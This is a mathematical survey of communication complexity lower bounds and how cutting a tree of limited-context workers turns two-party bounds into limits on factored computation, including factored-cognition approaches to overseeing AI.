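# Communication complexity lower bounds and the limits of factored computation

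## Dividing a problem among readers who each see a part

Factored computation means solving a problem with many workers, each of whom sees only part of it and exchanges limited messages with the others. Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how many bits parties must exchange to compute a function when each holds only part of its input. It sets limits on factored computation because if the workers cannot solve a problem without a long exchange, no scheme that keeps their messages short will solve it.

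In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) build an experiment with language models around a small example. A customer orders a part with one of two connector types, and a part with one of those types arrives. One person knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Neither can tell alone whether the delivery was right, but they can if they tell each other the types. Suppose they instead exchange only their estimates of the probability that the types match. If the two types are independent and equally likely, each person correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match, whichever type that person saw, so exchanging estimates tells them nothing new.

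Making the message longer by writing 50% to twenty decimal places would not help, because the sender would have written the same thing after seeing the other connector. Probability estimates are enough in another of Chu and Shen's examples, in which three agents each read an unreliable sensor on the same machine, with errors that are independent given the machine's true state. Their separate estimates are enough to recover the probability that someone with all the readings would give. The information a message must contain therefore depends on the function the parties want to compute.

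### A tree of readers

The usual arrangement is a tree. Each node is one worker, human or model, with a limit on what it can read, and its fragment is the part of the input it holds. The root receives the question and writes subquestions for the nodes below it, which may write their own. Answers come back up, and the root composes the final answer from them. For the connector, the root might have two nodes below it, one with the order form and one with the delivery note. The root can finish the job if it asks each of them "which type?", but if it asks each "how likely is a match?", it gets 50% twice, even though the tree and what each node reads are the same.

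Factored cognition is the proposal to divide a reasoning problem among humans or AIs who each see only a part. *Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit research group Ought, describes a person who has fifteen minutes and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves with the same time limit. HCH ("humans consulting HCH") is the idealised tree in which the copies can also delegate. This matters to people who hope to supervise AI this way because a person may be able to check a small step even when they cannot check the whole. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes decomposition as a core strategy for letting less capable humans oversee more capable AI. This kind of supervision may not work for problems that do not split into small steps with short messages between them.

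Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, give a formal version with two operations. A "call" pauses the current work and opens a new context containing only the subtask. A "return" closes that context, discards its intermediate reasoning and passes only the answer to the parent. They measure the length of the longest single context, the depth of the nested calls, and the total number of tokens generated.

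*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a working system of this sort. The system stores a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment and shows the root model only details such as the prompt's length and a short prefix. The root model then writes code that runs further model calls on slices of the text. On a test that required comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a list, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 reading the prompt directly, while the recursive system scored 58.0 with one level of calls and 76.0 with three. The test had only 20 queries, and not all of the gain comes from delegation, since the same environment without sub-calls scored 43.9. The benefit of more levels also evidently depends on the problem. On a related test, where the work grows in proportion to the list's length, going from one level to three raised the score only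 from 56.0 to 58.0.

A designer can trade depth against other resources, including the message limit b. This is the maximum total number of bits that two nodes may exchange over the whole computation, counting every message in both directions.

Longer answers carry more information, but they also use up more of the reading limit of the node that receives them, so the tree needs more levels. Suppose a file has a million words and each node can read 1,000, not counting the words in the questions. The bottom level then needs 1,000 nodes. If every answer is one word long, the root can read all 1,000 answers itself, and the tree has one level above the bottom. With ten-word answers, a node can read only 100 of them, so the tree needs a middle layer of ten nodes. Answers of 100 words require three levels above the bottom. Answers of 500 words require ten levels, because a node can read only two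 of them, and nearly double the number of nodes.

Rereading also adds work. A root that asked for probabilities and got 50% twice can ask again for the types, but a new worker with no memory of the earlier visit has to read the order form from the top. With enough rereading and depth, small contexts can still carry out large computations. Yang and colleagues prove that if every call can read the whole input and has a little working space besides, recursion can carry out any computation whose running time is exponential in that working space, though the recursion may then be exponentially deep. They also point out that recursion doesn't shorten the input a call must read. The theorem therefore doesn't establish what a tree can compute when each node can hold only a fragment of the input. Answering that requires studying the messages between the nodes.

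*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) studies that case, with an input of length N split into equal, separate chunks for w agents. It uses four measures: width, the number of agents; size, the total number of steps they take; depth, the longest chain of steps in which each waits for the one before, which stands in for elapsed time; and the communication budget, the number of steps at which an agent sends something. Size can never exceed width times depth, so a job of 10,000 steps shared among 100 agents has a depth of at least 100. The paper shows that a single agent can imitate any such team with the same total number of steps, up to a constant factor, so dividing the work does not reduce the total by more than that factor. Division may reduce the elapsed time, but if a fixed number of messages is enough for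 a task however many agents share it, then one agent with the whole input could do that task in a fixed number of steps, so for any other task the number of messages must grow as agents are added.

### Two parties and a count of bits

The amount of communication a problem needs is easier to study in a model much simpler than the tree. In *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing*, Yao (1979) considered two people who each know one number. They take turns sending single bits until they can work out the value of a function of both numbers, and Yao asked for the smallest number of bits that will do. Later writers call the two people Alice, who holds x, and Bob, who holds y. Both know the function f, trust each other, and may agree on a method beforehand. The model counts the bits they send but not the computation each does alone.

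The method that they agree on is a protocol: fixed rules saying who speaks when and what they send, given their own fragment and the messages so far. Harsha and Koroth (2011), in *Introduction to communication complexity*, write it as a list of functions, one per message. Alice's first message depends on x alone, Bob's reply depends on y and that message, Alice's next depends on x and both earlier messages, and so on. The full record of messages on a given pair of inputs is the transcript, and for a protocol π its length in bits is |π(x, y)|. The deterministic communication complexity of f is then

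D(f) = min over π of ( max over (x, y) of |π(x, y)| ),

where π ranges over the protocols that give the right answer on every input. The inner maximum makes this a worst-case measure, since a protocol costs what it costs on its most expensive pair of inputs. The outer minimum picks the best protocol.

Alice can always send her whole input and have Bob reply with the answer, so if x has n bits, D(f) is at most n + 1. With two connector types, this takes two bits, one for the type and one for "match" or "no match". With a catalogue of 1,024 types, it takes eleven. For the matching problem, which the literature calls equality, Rao and Yehudayoff state in *Communication Complexity* that no deterministic protocol uses fewer than n + 1 bits to compare two n-bit strings.

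Other functions require far less communication. In Yao's own example, two people want to know whether the sum of their numbers is odd. One person can send a single bit indicating whether their number is odd, and the other can then work out the answer. Razborov, in *Communication Complexity*, asks whether x + y is divisible by 2010. Alice need only send the remainder of x on division by 2010, which takes eleven bits, and Bob replies with the answer, which takes one more. Twelve bits are therefore enough, however many digits the numbers have.

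Randomness can also make a large difference. R(f) is the number of bits that the parties need if they may toss coins and may give a wrong answer with some small fixed probability on any given input. Harsha and Koroth require a correct answer with probability at least 3/4. Other authors pick other constants, but the choice hardly matters because the parties can repeat the protocol to reduce the error. For equality, Rao and Yehudayoff describe a protocol of k + 1 bits that errs with probability at most 2 to the power −k, in which the parties use shared random bits to compute short fingerprints of their strings and compare those. If the order and the delivery note are each 10,000 bits long, the parties need 10,001 bits to be certain of the answer, but only 21 to keep the probability of error below one in a million. Disjointness, the problem of deciding whether two sets, one held by each party,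 have no element in common, still needs a number of bits proportional to n even with randomness.

The order of speaking can matter as much as the number of bits. A round is one party's turn to speak, and a one-way protocol has a single message, after which the receiver must answer. Suppose Bob has a ledger that lists one of two connector types for each of 1,024 deliveries. Alice knows one order number and the type that the customer wanted, and the question is whether the ledger shows that type for that order. If Alice speaks, Bob can decide after receiving eleven bits, ten for the order number and one for the type. If only Bob may speak, he must send all 1,024 bits to be sure that Alice can decide, because he does not know which entry she needs. With two rounds, Alice can send the ten-bit order number and decide from Bob's one-bit reply. Chu and Shen use a lookup problem of this kind to distinguish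 the cases in which asking before answering helps.

The discussion so far has taken for granted which party holds which part of the input. This division is called the partition, and Hayes (2011) notes that the complexity of a function may vary greatly with it. Suppose n customers each order one of two connectors, and Alice and Bob must determine whether every delivery was right. If Alice has all the order forms and Bob has all the delivery notes, this is the equality problem again, which takes n + 1 bits. If each of them instead has both documents for half of the customers, two bits are enough for any n. Alice checks her half and sends one bit, then Bob checks his and replies with the verdict. Theorists therefore distinguish the complexity under the worst partition from the complexity under the best partition that gives the parties equal shares. In a tree of workers, often nobody has chosen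 the partition deliberately. For example, a program that cuts a file every thousand words may well put the order forms in one place and the delivery notes in another.

### Why free thinking makes the limits useful

A working protocol gives an upper bound, because it shows that some number of bits is enough. A lower bound is a proof that no protocol can use fewer than a stated number. Lower bounds are usually much harder to prove. As Braverman (2022) explains in *Communication and information complexity*, an upper bound takes one algorithm, while a lower bound has to rule out all of them. Razborov warns that newcomers make the mistake of starting with a phrase like "let i be the first bit that the protocol compares". A protocol need not compare bits one by one, or do anything else that looks sensible. Some good protocols seem aimless until the last moment, and a proof has to cover those too.

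The assumption that each party has unlimited computing power is the most useful part of the model for a question about trees of human or AI workers, although it looks like the least realistic. A lower bound proved under this assumption also holds for any weaker party, and so for any person or model at a node. Even a gifted engineer who sees only the delivery note cannot tell what the customer ordered, because nothing on the note depends on the order. A better model at each node will not remove such a limit. Many of these bounds are also unconditional, in Braverman's term, meaning that they do not rest on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP, the assumption behind most claims that a problem is hard to compute.

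Conversely, a small D(f) does not show that a team of people or models can solve the problem with short messages. D(f) is defined for parties with unlimited computing power, so a short protocol may require work that no real node could do. Under standard assumptions, some functions are easy to compute with all the input in one place, but every short protocol for them requires an impractical amount of computation from the parties.

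A large D(f) also doesn't mean that short messages fail on most inputs. If 99 deliveries in 100 are correct, Bob can say "match" without hearing from Alice and be right 99% of the time. D(f) and R(f) both require good performance on every pair of inputs, including the rare wrong delivery. For randomized protocols, Braverman states that R(f) equals the communication the best protocol needs on the hardest probability distribution over inputs. A high R(f) guarantees that every protocol using less communication is too inaccurate on some distribution, but the inputs a real team meets may not resemble that distribution.

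Two-party communication bounds can also apply to a tree of a thousand nodes. Rao and Yehudayoff describe a similar extension from 1979, prompted by engineers' questions about computer chips. A chip of area A can have thousands of components, but it can always be cut into two parts, each with a similar share of the inputs, by severing only about √A wires. If we treat each part as one person, the signals on the severed wires become a conversation between them. If the function needs a conversation of t bits, the area must be at least about t², however the designer lays out the components. The same method works for a tree of readers: we divide the tree in two, pool everything that the nodes on each side know, and count the bits that cross between the sides.

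## Proofs that two parties must exchange many bits, from 1979

Cutting a tree in two gives a useful limit only if there is a proof that the two sides must exchange many bits. The basic method for such proofs goes back to Yao's 1979 paper. It covers every protocol at once because it depends only on which pairs of inputs lead to the same transcript, not on what the messages mean.

### Cutting a table into rectangles

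We can write any function f as a table, or matrix, with a row for each input x Alice might hold, a column for each input y Bob might hold, and the value f(x, y) in each cell. For equality of 3-bit strings, the table has eight rows and eight columns, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. Each line below shows one row, with its eight cells in order from y = 000 to y = 111.

| Alice's string x | Values of f(x, y) |
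|---|---|
| 000 | 10000000 |
| 001 | 01000000 |
| 010 | 00100000 |
| 011 | 00010000 |
| 100 | 00001000 |
| 101 | 00000100 |
| 110 | 00000010 |
| 111 | 00000001 |

Before anyone speaks, the true inputs could be in any of the 64 cells. If Alice sends the first bit of her string and it is 0, only the top four rows remain possible. Her messages depend only on x and on what the parties have already sent, so they can rule out only whole rows. Bob's messages rule out columns in the same way. At every stage, the remaining cells are therefore all the combinations of some set of rows with some set of columns. Theorists call such a set of cells a rectangle, even when its rows or columns are not adjacent.

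A deterministic protocol of at most c bits has at most 2^c possible transcripts, so it cuts the table into at most 2^c rectangles. The transcript determines the answer, so if the protocol is always right, each rectangle must contain only 0s or only 1s. To prove that c bits are too few, it is enough to show that the table cannot be divided into 2^c or fewer such rectangles.

The diagonal cells (000, 000) and (001, 001) both contain a 1. A rectangle that includes both also includes the cell (000, 001), which contains a 0. The same happens with any other two diagonal cells, so the eight 1s need eight separate rectangles, and the 0s need at least one more. Three bits give at most eight rectangles, so the parties need at least four bits. Four are enough because Alice can send her three bits, which cuts the table into single rows, and Bob's one-bit reply then separates the 1 in her row from the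 seven 0s. The same argument applies to n-bit strings, which need at least 2^n + 1 rectangles, so D = n + 1.

The diagonal is an example of a fooling set. Gladkov and Mitrofanov (2026), in *The Odd Shift Is Not Sofic in Dimensions d ≥ 3*, define a fooling set as a collection of input pairs that all have the same value, such that for any two of them, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), at least one of the crossed pairs (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) has a different value. No two members can share a single-valued rectangle, so if a fooling set has s members, the parties need at least log s bits (logarithms in this section are to base 2).

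Disjointness has a fooling set just as large. Pairing every set A with its complement gives 2^n disjoint pairs. If A and B are different sets, one of them, say A, contains an element e that the other lacks. Then e is in the complement of B, so A intersects the complement of B. The parties therefore need 2^n rectangles for the answer "disjoint" and at least one for "not disjoint", so again D = n + 1.

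Another method uses the rank of the matrix, which is the largest number of its rows such that none is a combination of the others. A matrix with 1s in one rectangle and 0s elsewhere has rank 1, because all its non-zero rows are identical. The table for f is the sum of such matrices, one for each rectangle where the protocol answers 1, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. The number of these rectangles is therefore at least the rank of the table. Counting one more rectangle for the 0s gives

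D(f) ≥ log(rank(f) + 1).

*Lossless Hardness Condensation in Deterministic Communication Complexity* (2026) credits the rank bound to Mehlhorn and Schmidt, who published it in 1982. Equality has rank 2^n, so the bound again gives n + 1 bits. In Yao's example, the parties want to know whether the sum of two numbers is odd, and the table is a checkerboard of rank 2. The bound is log 3, which rounds up to two bits, exactly the number they must exchange for both to know the answer.

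Rank can prove much larger lower bounds than fooling sets can. In the inner product problem, Alice and Bob each hold an n-bit string and want to know whether the number of positions where both have a 1 is odd. The table has rank 2^n − 1, so they must exchange at least n bits. But no fooling set for this problem has more than (n + 1)² members. For 1,000-bit strings, rank proves a bound of 1,000 bits, while fooling sets can prove at most 20.

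### Fingerprints and lookups

These arguments all rely on the protocol never making a mistake. For equality, the parties can save nearly all the bits by accepting a small chance of error, even if they share no random bits beforehand. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a string of 10,000 bits and read it as a number. Alice picks one of the first million primes at random, tells Bob which one, and sends the remainder when her number is divided by it. Bob compares this with his own remainder and tells Alice whether they match. If the strings are equal, the remainders always match. If the strings differ, the remainders match only when the prime divides the difference between the numbers. That difference is less than 2^10,000, so it has fewer than 10,000 prime factors, and the chance that Alice picked one of them is below 1%. Naming the prime takes 20 bits, the remainder takes at most 24, and the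 reply takes one, for a total of at most 45 bits instead of 10,001. For strings of n bits, this method uses O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times log n.

The fingerprints of k + 1 bits that Rao and Yehudayoff describe are shorter because they use shared random bits. The parties use these bits to choose a random subset of the positions, and Alice reports whether her string has an odd number of 1s there. If the strings differ at some position, including or leaving out that position changes whether the two parities agree, so exactly half of all subsets reveal the difference. Alice reports k such parities and Bob replies with the verdict, so the number of bits exchanged does not depend on n. Braverman notes that the gap between shared and private coins is never very large, so theorists can mostly ignore it. In any case, log n bits is small compared with n.

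Lookups benefit much less from randomness. In the INDEX problem, a simpler form of the ledger problem, one party holds a table of n bits and the other wants the entry at one position. If the holder of the table sends the only message, and it has fewer than n bits, two different tables must produce the same message. Those tables differ at some position, and a receiver who wants the entry there will be wrong for one of them.

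Suppose now that the receiver may be wrong 10% of the time, and that the table is filled with fair coin tosses. Before the message arrives, the receiver has one bit of uncertainty about each entry. To guess an entry correctly 90% of the time, the receiver can have at most 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it, so the message must carry at least 0.531 bits of information about every entry. These amounts add up because the entries are independent. A message can't carry more bits of information than it contains, so a table of n entries requires a message of at least 0.531n bits, which is 544 bits for 1,024 entries.

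If the other party speaks first, 11 bits are enough, as with the ledger. No deterministic protocol can do better, because the table for INDEX has rank n, which gives a lower bound of log 1,025, or 11 bits when rounded up. A worker who must summarise a ledger before anyone has chosen the question is in the same position as the party who sends 544 bits.

### Inner product and discrepancy

If a protocol may err, its rectangles can contain both 0s and 1s. To prove a bound for such protocols, we can fix a probability distribution μ over the inputs and show that every large rectangle contains 0s and 1s with nearly equal probability, so any answer given there is little better than a guess. The discrepancy of a rectangle is the absolute difference between the probabilities of its 0s and its 1s. The discrepancy of f, written Disc(f), is the largest discrepancy of any rectangle.

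Suppose a protocol of c bits is right with probability ½ + ε. The probability of a right answer then exceeds that of a wrong one by 2ε. Each rectangle contributes at most Disc(f) to this excess, and there are at most 2^c rectangles, so 2ε ≤ 2^c · Disc(f). Rearranging gives the bound that Braverman states,

c ≥ log(2ε / Disc(f)).

For the inner product, suppose every pair of inputs is equally likely, and the table has +1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1. The table has N = 2^n rows and N columns. Any two different rows agree in exactly half of the columns, so their entrywise products sum to zero. For a rectangle with |A| rows and |B| columns, we add up the entries of those |A| rows in each of the table's N columns. When we square these column totals and sum the squares, the products of different rows cancel, leaving |A|N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the entries in the rectangle then sum to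 at most √(|A||B|N) in absolute value, which is never more than N^1.5. Each cell has probability 1/N², so the discrepancy is at most 1/√N, or 2^(−n/2).

The parties must therefore exchange at least n/2 + log(2ε) bits. If their strings have 1,000 bits each, they need at least 495 bits of communication to be right 51% of the time, which is barely better than tossing a coin. The result depends on how the input is divided between the parties. If one party held the first 500 bits of both strings and the other held the rest, they could find the answer by sending one bit each.

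### Why every element costs something in disjointness

Discrepancy cannot give a strong bound for disjointness, because two bits are enough to answer correctly with probability slightly above ½. The parties use shared coins to pick a random element and tell each other whether they hold it. If both do, they answer "not disjoint". Otherwise they toss a coin that favours "disjoint" very slightly. With the right bias, they are correct with probability at least ½ + 1/(4n) on every pair of sets. The formula above implies that the discrepancy is at least 1/(8n) under every distribution, so for n = 1,000 the method cannot prove a bound above 13 bits.

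The number of bits required is nevertheless proportional to n. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved this in the 1980s, and Razborov soon found a much simpler proof. Braverman describes a distribution on which the problem is hard. Each element independently goes to Alice alone, Bob alone or neither, with equal probability, so the sets are disjoint. Then, with probability one half, a random element is given to both. The two cases differ in a single element, and neither party can tell from their own set which element it is.

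In 2002, Bar-Yossef, Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar gave a proof that explains why the number of bits Alice and Bob must exchange grows with every element. For each element, Alice and Bob each have a bit that records whether their own set contains it. The sets intersect if and only if both bits are 1 for some element, so disjointness is built from n copies of the two-bit function AND. The proof measures how much the transcript reveals about the inputs when the sets are disjoint.

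A transcript of c bits reveals at most c bits of information. The inputs for different elements are independent, as the table entries were in INDEX, so the information about each element adds up to at most c, and the transcript reveals at most c/n bits about some element. Alice and Bob can use that element to compute the AND of two bits, a held by Alice and b held by Bob. They place a and b at that element and generate inputs for the others. For each of the others, they toss a shared coin to choose whose bit is 0, and the other party tosses a private coin to set its bit. The generated elements are never in both sets, so Alice and Bob can run the disjointness protocol to learn whether a and b are both 1, and its transcript reveals at most c/n bits about a and b.

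It remains to show that c/n cannot be very small. For any transcript t, the probability that t occurs on inputs (a, b) is one number that depends only on a times another that depends only on b, because each message depends on the sender's input and the messages so far. This is the rectangle property in a form that holds for randomised protocols. It follows that

P(t | 0,0) · P(t | 1,1) = P(t | 0,1) · P(t | 1,0).

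If the transcript revealed nothing when at most one bit is 1, then P(t | 0,0), P(t | 0,1) and P(t | 1,0) would all be equal, and by the equation P(t | 1,1) would equal them too. The parties would then wrongly give the same answer on (1,1) as on (0,0). A more careful calculation shows that a protocol that is usually right must reveal at least some constant amount of information, so c is at least that constant times n.

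Braverman reports that the exact constant is known. As the allowed error shrinks towards zero, the number of bits exchanged per element approaches the information that the parties must reveal to compute AND when they never both hold a 1, which is about 0.48 bits. In the best method for computing AND, a clock runs from 0 to 1. A party with a 0 picks a random moment in that interval, and a party with a 1 waits until the end. The first party whose moment arrives announces a 0, and the other never has to say which bit it holds. Real protocols can only approximate the continuous clock, and one with r messages reveals more than the minimum by an amount proportional to 1/r².

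### Hard inputs and ordinary ones

The 495-bit bound for the inner product holds when both strings are uniformly random, so the objection that real inputs may be easier than the worst case has little force. A protocol that exchanges far fewer bits fails on about half of all inputs.

In the disjointness problem, if the parties fill both sets by tossing a fair coin for every element, the sets are disjoint with probability (¾)^n, which is about 0.3% for n = 20. The parties can therefore answer "not disjoint" without exchanging anything and almost always be right. More generally, about √n · log n bits are enough whenever the two sets are independent, whatever the distribution of each set.

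The protocol keeps a list of elements that might still be in both sets. If either party has at most √n of the listed elements, that party sends them all and the other answers. Otherwise, Alice calculates the chance that a random set from Bob's distribution, given what he has said so far, shares no listed element with hers. If the chance is below 1%, she declares that the sets intersect. If it is higher, the parties use shared coins to draw a sequence of random sets from Bob's distribution, and Alice names the first one that shares no listed element with hers. Naming it takes about ten bits on average. Both parties now know more than √n listed elements that Alice does not have, so they remove these and start again. They can do this at most √n times before the list is empty.

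The protocol works because Alice's and Bob's sets are independent. Both parties know the distribution of Bob's set given the conversation so far, so they can draw random samples from it together. If the sets were correlated, this distribution would also depend on Alice's set, which only she knows. Babai, Frankl and Simon showed in 1986 that some independent distributions still require about √n bits.

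For a million elements, √n is only 1,000, so independence makes a large practical difference. But fragments of one file usually describe the same events, as an order form and a delivery note do, so there is no reason to expect them to be independent. The theorem does not show that ordinary correlations require as much communication as the hard distribution above, which hides a single common element.

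### Solving many problems together

A tree rarely has to solve just one problem, so it matters whether k separate copies of a problem cost k times as much as one. In the proof for disjointness, information added up exactly across the elements. Braverman makes this into a general theory. The information cost of a protocol is the amount that Alice learns about y from the conversation plus the amount that Bob learns about x:

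IC(π) = I(Y; Π | X) + I(X; Π | Y),

where Π is the transcript and I is the number of bits of information that one thing gives about another. The information cost of a problem is the lowest value that protocols for it can approach.

The information cost of two independent problems is the sum of their separate costs. It is at most the sum because the parties can solve the problems one after the other. It is at least the sum because any protocol for both problems can be used to solve either one alone, and the information revealed in these two uses adds up to what the joint protocol reveals. To solve only the first problem, Bob invents inputs for the second, sends Alice hers and keeps his own private. To solve only the second, Alice invents inputs for the first and sends Bob his. Bob keeps his invented input private because the protocol could reveal too much if he sent both.

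When the parties may err with some small probability on each copy of a problem, the number of bits they need per copy approaches the problem's information cost as the number of copies grows. A single copy can require far more bits. Ganor, Kol and Raz found a function whose communication cost is exponential in its information cost, which is the largest gap possible. Two workers with many instances of such a function can exchange far fewer bits by solving them all in one conversation than by solving each separately.

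These savings also have a limit. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a slight difference in the allowed error, k copies always require at least √k times as much communication as one, so 100 copies require at least about ten times as much. Braverman also describes a result that if the number of bits the parties may exchange is well below k times the information cost, the probability that they get all k answers right is exponentially small in k.

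An XOR lemma is a similar statement about parties who need only the parity of the k answers. Suppose they answer each copy independently and are right 90% of the time, a margin of 80 percentage points over wrong answers. For the parity of 20 answers, the margin falls to 0.8^20, or about 1%, so they are right only 50.6% of the time. An XOR lemma states that no joint method can do much better within a given budget. The inner product is the parity of n copies of AND, and its discrepancy bound of 2^(−n/2) decays in the same way, by a factor of about 0.71 per copy.

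The strict direct-sum conjecture is false for deterministic protocols, which make no errors. Under this conjecture, solving k copies of a problem takes exactly k times as many bits of communication as solving one. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a family of functions, defined on every pair of inputs, for which solving several instances together takes fewer bits than solving them separately. An automated system proved the whole result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, including the rank bound the argument relies on. The counterexample does not rule out the weaker conjecture that k copies always take at least some fixed fraction of k times the bits needed for one.

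### The log-rank conjecture

The rank bound is easy to use, but it could in principle be far too low. The simplest upper bound is D(f) ≤ rank(f) + 1. A table of rank r has r columns whose entries in any row determine the rest of that row. Alice sends her row's entries in those columns, and Bob works out the rest of the row and replies with the answer. For a table of rank 2^20, the two bounds place D(f) between 21 bits and about a million.

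Lovász and Saks conjectured in 1988 that D(f) is at most some fixed power of log rank(f), which would put it near the lower end of the possible range. If this log-rank conjecture is right, rank alone roughly determines how much deterministic communication every two-party problem needs.

The conjecture can also be stated in terms of rectangles. As *On the Binary Rank of Matrices with Constant Real Rank* (2026) explains, if p is the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangles that make up all the 1s in the table, then D(f) is at least log p and at most a constant times (log p)². The conjecture therefore says that the 1s in a low-rank table always split into few rectangles. In *The Log-Rank Conjecture*, Hambardzumyan, Lovett and Shirley (2025) propose a weaker version that is still equivalent to the original, so mathematicians can try to prove that instead.

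D(f) is not always proportional to log rank(f). Raz and Spieker gave the first counterexample, as Gladkov and Mitrofanov recount. Alice and Bob each hold a way of pairing up the same two groups of n points, and they must decide whether their pairings together form one closed loop. The logarithm of the rank is at most proportional to n, but the parties must exchange at least a constant times n · log log n bits. The largest known gap is now quadratic. *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* (Pabbaraju, 2026) constructs problems for which D(f) is at least a constant times (log rank(f))², whereas earlier versions of this bound were weaker by logarithmic factors.

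The best general upper bound grows much faster with rank than the number of bits Pabbaraju's examples need. Lovett proved that D(f) is at most a constant times √rank(f) · log rank(f), and Sudakov and Tomon removed the logarithm in 2023 (Zhang 2026, *Parity Decision Trees of Depth O(4^d log ‖f̂‖₁) for Boolean Functions*). Ignoring constants, Pabbaraju's examples need about 400 bits for a table of rank 2^20, while Sudakov and Tomon's theorem guarantees that about 1,000 are enough. At rank 2^100, the figures are 10,000 bits and about 10^15.

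A parallel conjecture for randomised protocols uses the lowest rank of any matrix whose entries are all close to those of f. This conjecture is false, and the open-problems entry *Log-rank conjecture* credits Chattopadhyay, Mande and Sherif with disproving it.

The deterministic conjecture was still open in November 2026, when Gladkov and Mitrofanov described it as open and Zhang wrote that the general case appears out of reach. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an early-October selection of AI-generated proofs that includes one of the Unique Games Conjecture, has no entry for the deterministic conjecture. Zhang proved the conjecture for some functions that depend only on which positions of x and y differ. Any such function can be written as a polynomial with arithmetic that tracks only whether numbers are odd or even. Earlier work had confirmed the conjecture when the polynomial's degree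 stays below a fixed constant, and Zhang extended this to degrees that grow in proportion to log log rank(f).

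## From two parties to a tree: cuts, partitions and parity

To turn a bound for two parties into a bound for a tree, we need to cut the tree into two sides so that each holds a fair share of the input and few messages pass between them. In a binary tree, cutting one edge is always enough.

### Cutting one edge

Suppose that only the leaves read the input, that each fragment goes to exactly one leaf, and that no leaf holds more than two thirds of the input. We start at the root, which has the whole input below it, and keep stepping down to the child with more of the input until we reach a node with at most two thirds. Its parent has more than two thirds, and this node has at least half of its parent's share, so it has more than one third. The edge above it therefore separates between one third and two thirds of the input from the rest.

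Now give Alice every fragment below that edge and Bob all the others. Alice works out what each node on her side would do, and Bob does the same on his side, which includes the root. They only need to talk when a message crosses the edge. At the end Bob knows the answer, and he can tell Alice with one more bit. This is a two-party protocol of at most b + 1 bits, so

b ≥ D(f) − 1,

where D(f) is the cost under the partition that the edge creates. If the nodes toss coins and may err, R(f) replaces D(f). Because b covers the whole computation, a parent that asks ten follow-up questions has to fit all of them, and all the replies, into b bits.

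A binary tree with 1,000 leaves that each read 1,000 bits of a million-bit input has 1,998 edges. If each message is limited to 1,000 bits, the messages can carry almost two million bits in total, but only 1,000 of those bits can cross the edge that we cut. Theorems in Hromkovic's *Communication Complexity and Parallel Computing* (1997) imply that for almost every function of a million bits, at least 333,332 bits must cross any edge that separates between one third and two thirds of the input from the rest. The tree cannot compute any of these functions. Better models at the nodes would not help, and neither would more levels, because a deeper binary tree also has such an edge.

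The argument assumes that the tree and the assignment of fragments are fixed before any node reads the input. If what one node reads determines which fragments later nodes read, the partition depends on the input and the bound no longer follows directly. Alice and Bob can both have a copy of any text that every node reads, such as the question, and the bound then applies to the rest of the input.

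Much of a real file may be irrelevant, so a cut that splits the file evenly could leave everything relevant on one side. To prevent this, Hromkovic chooses a subset of the input and requires the partition to split that subset evenly. The same approach works in a tree. If only 20,000 of the million bits matter, we count only those on the way down and find an edge with roughly 7,000 to 13,000 of them below it, provided no leaf holds more than two thirds of them.

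### Wider trees and repeated reading

If nodes can have more than two children, cutting one edge may not be enough. When a root has 1,000 leaves directly below it, each edge separates only a thousandth of the input, so we have to cut several edges below the same node. As before, we walk down to the last node that has more than two thirds of the input. If one of its children has at least a third, we cut the edge above that child. Otherwise, we give Alice the children one at a time, largest first, until she has at least a third of the input. The last child added less than a third, so she ends up with less than two thirds.

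If the node has k children, Alice never needs more than half of them, rounded up. The larger half of the children hold at least half of what lies below the node, which is more than a third of the input. Each crossing edge carries at most b bits, so

b × ⌈k/2⌉ ≥ D(f) − 1.

With 1,000-bit messages, the functions that need 333,332 bits require at least 334 crossing edges, so some node must have at least 667 children. All of those edges meet at one node, which has to read or write 333,332 bits, a third of the input's length. If that node can handle only 100,000 bits, the tree can't compute these functions however many children the node has, because adding children spreads the bits over more messages without reducing the total the node must read or write.

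Some trees give the same fragment to several leaves. We can still divide the fragments between Alice and Bob and let each of them simulate the leaves that read their fragments. The number of edges between the two sides, multiplied by b, must then be at least D(f) − 1. Suppose a root goes through the file r times, each time with a fresh copy of the same binary tree. Cutting the same edge in every copy gives r crossing edges, so with 1,000-bit messages these functions need at least 334 passes. The argument fails if a leaf reads fragments from both sides, because neither Alice nor Bob can compute its messages alone.

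### The same cut in chips and networks

The method comes from chip design, where Thompson used it in 1979 to relate a chip's area A to its running time T. About √A wires cross the cut, and in time T they can carry about T√A bits, so A × T² must be at least about D(f)². Hromkovic credits Lipton and Sedgewick, and separately Yao, with making the link to communication complexity explicit in 1981. A cut might cross a thousand wires in a chip with a million components but only one edge in a binary tree, so the limit on a tree is much tighter.

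Theorists also use the cut to bound the running time of networks. *Smaller Cuts, Higher Lower Bounds* (2021) describes the usual model, in which n computers each send messages of about log n bits to their neighbours in every round. The number of rounds must be at least about D(f) divided by the product of log n and the number of cut edges. The binary tree with 1,000 leaves has 1,999 nodes, so log n is about 11. If the nodes can send 11 bits each way per round, moving 333,332 bits across one edge takes at least 15,152 rounds.

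### Choosing the partition

All these bounds depend on which fragments lie on each side of the cut, and whoever divides the problem can often choose. Papadimitriou and Sipser's 1982 definition of communication complexity accounts for this choice by using the best partition that gives each party half of the input. If the shares didn't have to be equal, one party could hold the whole input and no communication would be needed. Hromkovic explains that chip designers need this version because they cannot know in advance which inputs will enter which part of a chip. A limit that applies to every chip therefore has to hold for every balanced partition.

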